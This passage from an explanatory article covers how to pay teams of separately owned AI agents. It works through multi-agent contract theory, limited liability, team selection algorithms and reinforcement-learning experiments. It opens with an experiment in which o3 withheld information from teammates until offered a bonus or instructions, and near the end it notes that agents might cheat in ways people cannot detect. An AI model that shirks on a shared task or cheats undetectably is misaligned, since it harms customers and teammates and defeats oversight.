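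The o3 result is the hardest to classify. Sending information neither raised nor lowered the sender's own revenue, so a selfish agent would have been indifferent, and the instructions gave o3 a reason to send. The bonus worked, but this doesn't prove that a bad incentive caused the original failure, because an agent that mistakes teamwork for bargaining may also start sharing when paid to. Explicit instructions also helped o3 without any payment.

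## How should a team of AI agents with different owners be paid?

A company might hire two AI agents owned by different firms, one to write a piece of software and the other to test it. The company has to pay the agents' owners in money, unlike in training, where rewards are only numbers. Each firm pays for its own agent's computing and can turn the job down. The company can see whether the finished software works, but not which model each firm ran or how long it let the model reason.

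An AI agent's effort is computing that its owner pays for, so the owner can gain from shirking even if the agent doesn't dislike work. A firm that runs a cheaper model saves money on every job, while most of the loss from a failed project falls on the customer and the other firm.

The customer can't threaten the agents with unlimited fines either. An AI agent may own nothing that a court could seize, and a small firm can go bankrupt. Contracts in this field therefore usually respect limited liability, which *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) defines as payments that go only from the principal to the agents. This rules out the contract that kept Ada's colleagues working by threatening each with a $4,600 fine. In the simplest case, it also makes agents willing to sign, because an agent that can idle for free and never has to pay can't lose by signing. If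 its owner could earn a profit elsewhere, the customer has to offer more.

### The share each agent needs

The standard model grew out of research on computer networks. In *Combinatorial agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006) had in mind systems like the internet, whose parts belong to different parties with their own goals. The sender of a data packet can see whether it arrived, but often not what the routers along the way did.

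Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, study a general version. Each agent i either works, at a cost of cᵢ, or does nothing. The project succeeds with probability f(S) when the agents in the set S work, and a success is worth 1 to the customer. After a success, agent i receives a share αᵢ of that value, and after a failure it receives nothing. If the rest of the team is working, agent i gains by working only if

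αᵢ × [f(S) − f(S without i)] ≥ cᵢ.

To motivate the agent, its share must therefore be at least its cost divided by its marginal effect on the chance of success. An agent whose work matters less needs a larger share, because it would still collect most of its pay if it left the work to the others. The customer keeps whatever fraction the agents don't receive.

Suppose a success is worth $1,000 and working costs each of two agents $90. The chance of success is 0.5 if only one of them works and 0.8 if both do.

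| Agents hired | Share for each | Customer keeps, on average | Agents' total gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.09/0.5 = 18% | 82% of $500 = $410 | $0 | $410 |
| Both | 0.09/0.3 = 30% | 40% of $800 = $320 | $300 | $620 |

The customer hires one agent, although hiring both would create $210 more surplus. In a team of two, each agent could idle and still collect 30% of $1,000 half the time, or $150 on average. To get each agent to work, the customer has to leave it at least $150 after its costs. An agent hired alone would earn nothing by idling, so the customer only has to cover its costs.

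Limited liability makes the second agent too expensive. If each agent could put down a $150 deposit and lose it when the project failed, the customer could pay each agent the same $300 for a success, including the returned deposit, and keep the whole $620. Unlike a budget breaker, this customer would still much prefer the project to succeed. Observing effort would help just as much, because the customer could then pay each agent $90 for working. Monitoring both agents would therefore be worth up to $210.

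*Combinatorial agency* (2012), the later journal article, emphasises that the value of monitoring depends on how the agents' work fits together. If the project always failed unless both agents worked, an idle agent would earn nothing, so each would need a share of only 11.25%. The customer would keep the full $620 without monitoring either agent. As with the group bonus, both agents might still stay idle, but the model assumes that they settle on the equilibrium the customer likes best.

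Free help can even make the customer worse off. In *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan found cases in which the customer gains by asking agents to do less, even though the extra effort is free. For example, an agent with a cost of $200 might succeed 80% of the time alone, a free backup model 50%, and the two together 82%. Without the backup, the paid agent needs a 25% share and the customer keeps $600. With the backup, the paid agent's work raises the chance of success by only 32 percentage points, so it needs a 62.5% share and the customer keeps about $308.

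### Finding a good team

The formula gives the shares for any chosen team, so the customer's remaining problem is whom to hire. With n candidates there are 2ⁿ possible teams, and how hard it is to find a good one depends on the type of f. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) sets out the main types. In the table, a "fixed fraction" guarantee means that a fast algorithm always finds a team that earns at least a set proportion of the highest possible profit, however many candidates there are.

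| Type of f | How agents' work combines | What a fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each agent adds a fixed amount | As close to the best profit as the customer likes, though finding the exact best is hard |
| Submodular | An agent adds less to a larger team | A fixed fraction, but not arbitrarily close to the best |
| XOS | The team can do the job in several ways, each additive, and uses the best | A fixed fraction, if the algorithm can ask demand queries |
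| Subadditive | Two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve apart | At most about 1/√n of the best in the worst case |
| Supermodular | An agent adds more to a larger team | No fixed fraction, under a standard assumption in computer science |

The algorithms get information about f through two kinds of query. A value query returns the probability that a particular team succeeds. A demand query takes a price for each agent and returns the team with the highest probability of success minus the sum of its members' prices.

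The method for submodular and XOS functions uses such prices, although nobody pays them. In a simplified version, Dütting and colleagues set each agent's price at half the square root of the product of its cost and the best team's chance of success. The demand query then returns a team with at least half the best team's chance of success. Each member raises the team's chance of success by at least its own price, since otherwise dropping that member would give a better answer to the query.

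The algorithm then removes members until every remaining agent's marginal effect, mᵢ, satisfies mᵢ² ≥ 2cᵢf(S). Dividing both sides by 2mᵢf(S) shows that the agent's share, cᵢ/mᵢ, is at most mᵢ/(2f(S)). For functions of these types, the marginal effects sum to at most f(S), so the shares sum to at most one half. The customer therefore keeps at least half the value.

The guaranteed fractions are small. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) improved the guarantee for XOS functions from about 1/258 to 1/188, which is still only about half a per cent of the possible gain. These guarantees cover the worst case, and an algorithm can do much better on ordinary problems. With 20 candidates, a computer given f can check all of the roughly one million possible teams.

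Knowing f is likely to be the harder part. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,500 trial runs, and the shares depend on differences between such rates. Suppose the customer in the first example hires both agents but believes that the second adds 32 points instead of 30. It offers each a share of 28.1%, so an agent gains $84 from working alongside the other but has to spend $90 to do it. One agent will then leave the work to the other, and the customer keeps $219 instead of $320. Offering each agent 32% would have cost the customer only $32, so it is safer to pay slightly too much. The customer also has to know the agents' costs, which their owners have good reason to exaggerate.

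### Surplus, budgets and hiring one agent at a time

A public body might care more about the total surplus than its own profit. It would hire both agents in the example, since their shares add up to only 60%. Aharoni and colleagues compared the best profit with the highest surplus from any team whose shares add up to no more than 100%. When returns diminish, the best surplus is never more than five times the best profit. For XOS functions, they proved a limit of 188 times. For subadditive functions, the ratio can grow with the square root of the number of agents.

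There is no limit when agents strengthen one another's work. Suppose each of two agents has a cost of $100, and a project worth $1,000 succeeds 10% of the time with one of them and 30% with both. One agent alone would need to be paid $1,000 for a success, and two would need $500 each. The customer earns nothing either way, so it has no reason to commission the project, even though using both agents would create $100 of surplus.

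Customers also have limited budgets. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (*Budget-Feasible Contracts*, 2025) capped the total share that the agents can receive. For XOS functions, they proved that a fast algorithm can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit, surplus or chance of success. They also found that halving the budget reduces the best result by at most a constant factor, provided the smaller budget could still motivate any one agent on its own. In the example, cutting the cap from 60% to 30% means hiring one agent instead of two, which lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5.

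Those results assume that an agent either works or doesn't, but the owner of an AI agent can usually choose among several models and many amounts of computing. *One Action Too Many* (2025) extends the budgeted problem to agents with several possible actions and shows that good contracts can then be hard even to approximate.

Several customers may want to pay for the same team, for instance when many companies depend on one piece of shared software, but each would prefer that the others pay. In *BROCADE* (2026), a broker collects the customers' bids and separately decides how to motivate the agents. Under the rules, each customer does best by bidding honestly. The rules also guarantee a fixed fraction of a benchmark in which the customers' combined value can be spent on agents.

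The problem changes when each agent has its own task and the customer can see each result. *Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) studies the case where the customer has a budget that is worth nothing to them if left unspent. The best contracts always divide the whole budget among the agents that succeed. A bonus that the group receives only if everybody succeeds is never best in this setting, because it leaves money unspent that could have motivated someone.

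When individual results are visible, a customer can also get more successes from the same budget by hiring one agent at a time. Suppose a customer has $100 and offers a $40 bonus for success, and each agent succeeds half the time if it makes an effort. If the customer makes all its offers at once, it can afford only two, because both agents might succeed. It then gets one success on average. If it waits for each result before making the next offer, it can keep making offers until two agents have succeeded, which takes four offers on average.

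*Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of hiring with crowdworkers in mind. If each task has only a limited number of possible results, a fast algorithm can guarantee a sixteenth of the value that the best possible plan would achieve. The customer can also do better by changing the terms as results come in. In one example, a customer who fixes the contracts in advance gets at most five sixths of what one who adapts them gets. These results don't transfer directly to a team with one joint result, because the customer learns nothing about any single agent until the project is finished, and little even then.

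### Learning what to pay

A customer who doesn't know f or the agents' costs can learn by trying out contracts. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, report that simple contracts are much easier to learn this way than elaborate ones, even with only one agent. If the contract is a single percentage, the average loss per round compared with the best percentage shrinks as one over the cube root of the number of rounds. After a million rounds it is around 0.01 of the largest possible reward, ignoring constants. If the contract sets a separate payment for each of ten outcomes, the average loss in the worst case is still around 0.3 after a million rounds. A percentage is easier to learn because paying slightly too much costs only slightly more, whereas a small error in an elaborate contract can change what the agent does.

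Reinforcement learning can handle longer tasks. In the framework of Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a principal offers a new contract at every step, the agent takes a hidden action, and the visible outcome determines both the payment and the next situation. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The agent learns its best response to the current payments.
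2. The principal learns which action it wants at each step, then calculates the cheapest payments that make this action the agent's best choice.
3. The two repeat these steps until the contracts stop changing.

If both sides learn perfectly, a task of T steps needs at most T + 1 rounds. In one example, a good outcome is worth about $1.56 to the principal. The agent can produce it 90% of the time at a cost of $0.80, or 10% of the time for free. A $1 bonus for a good outcome is just enough to cover that cost, because the higher success rate raises the agent's expected pay by $0.80. The principal then earns $0.50 on average, compared with $0.16 if it pays nothing.

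The method finds contracts without empty threats. If the same choice came up twice, the principal could average about $1.06 over both steps, instead of $1.00, by threatening to withhold the second bonus after a bad first outcome. The agent would then have more reason to succeed the first time, so a first bonus of 90 cents would be enough. But after a bad first outcome, the principal would do better to offer the second bonus anyway, and an agent that foresaw this would ignore the threat.

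Ivanov and colleagues then tried two agents in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other. Selfish players take each other's coins, so the taker gains 0.2 but the other player can miss out on 1. An outside principal learned to maximise the players' combined reward while paying them as little as possible.

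The players reached the best possible combined reward, with payments just above 30% of that reward. New players trained from scratch with those payment rules held fixed did about as well and followed the principal's recommendations in 80% to 90% of situations. Paying each player a constant share of the combined reward cost the same but worked much less well, because it overpaid players when they had no incentive to take the wrong coin and underpaid them when they did.

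In this version, however, the principal sees both players' actions and bases payments on them, so contributions are no longer hidden. The experiment shows that a principal can learn to pay selfish agents for cooperating, but not whether it could do so if it saw only the total number of coins.

*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) added recruitment. It used Clean-up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. The game began with five harvesters, and the principal could recruit up to five cleaners and tax the harvesters to pay them. Each cleaner had to earn at least zero on average, and no harvester could end up worse off than before.

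Testing a contract required training all the agents again, so the method used a statistical model of earlier results to choose which contracts to test, and tested only 20 in each search. The best contract had five cleaners and a 4% tax. It raised each harvester's return from 30.27 to 49.96, while each cleaner earned 0.28. The harvesters received almost all of the gain because the participation rule only kept the cleaners from losing. The baseline game had no recruits and no tax, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payments and how much from having more agents.

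### What economists expect

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that shirking may largely disappear inside firms that use AI. Most people dislike work to some degree, but a designer can ostensibly give an AI agent a reward that leaves it no reason to shirk, which would make monitoring and incentive contracts unnecessary. They expect the structure of industry to change greatly if AI agents coordinate more easily than people, because coordination and incentive problems help limit the size of firms today.

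This argument works best when one firm controls all the agents. Separate owners will each design agents for their own profit, and an agent that follows its owner's instructions may save computing in a way that leaves its teammates worse off. In the hiring example, a single firm that owned both agents would run both for a total share of 30%, because it would consider how each agent's work affects the other's pay. The customer would keep $560, compared with $410 from hiring one independently owned agent. As long as several such firms competed for the job, customers would have a reason to buy whole teams from one supplier, which also favours larger firms.

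Hadfield and Koh are less sure about agents that deal with one another across firms. They cite experiments by Haupt and colleagues in which learning agents cooperated better once they could write formal contracts. But people also rely on informal agreements, which hold because both sides want to keep doing business and can pay each other. AI agents would need some equivalent of money or a record of past conduct to rely on such agreements. They might also find ways to cheat that people can't detect.

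The law would have to settle who pays when an agent breaks a contract. Hadfield and Koh describe two possibilities: every agent could be registered to a person or company that is accountable for it, or agents could become legal persons with their own assets that a court could seize. Either arrangement could loosen limited liability. If a court could collect $150 from each agent or its owner, the deposit contract would be possible, and the customer in the example would hire both agents.

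Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, propose a network in which agents at different institutions form temporary teams. The task's reward must cover each member's computing and communication costs, and the payments must add up to exactly that reward. They call a team incentive-compatible if no member would rather leave it. The firm of six would pass that test when everybody works efficiently, even though each worker would gain by staying and doing less work. A team of independently owned agents therefore needs a second test, of whether any member would gain this way.

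None of these papers describes a deployed system that pays separately owned AI agents a share of their joint result. Private agreements of this kind may exist, but the published evidence consists of theorems and simulations. Dütting and colleagues wrote in 2026 that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by the token or by subscription, and presented pay for performance as an alternative. A provider paid by the token gains from longer answers, and one paid by subscription gains from using less computing. Neither provider's pay for a job depends on whether the team succeeded.
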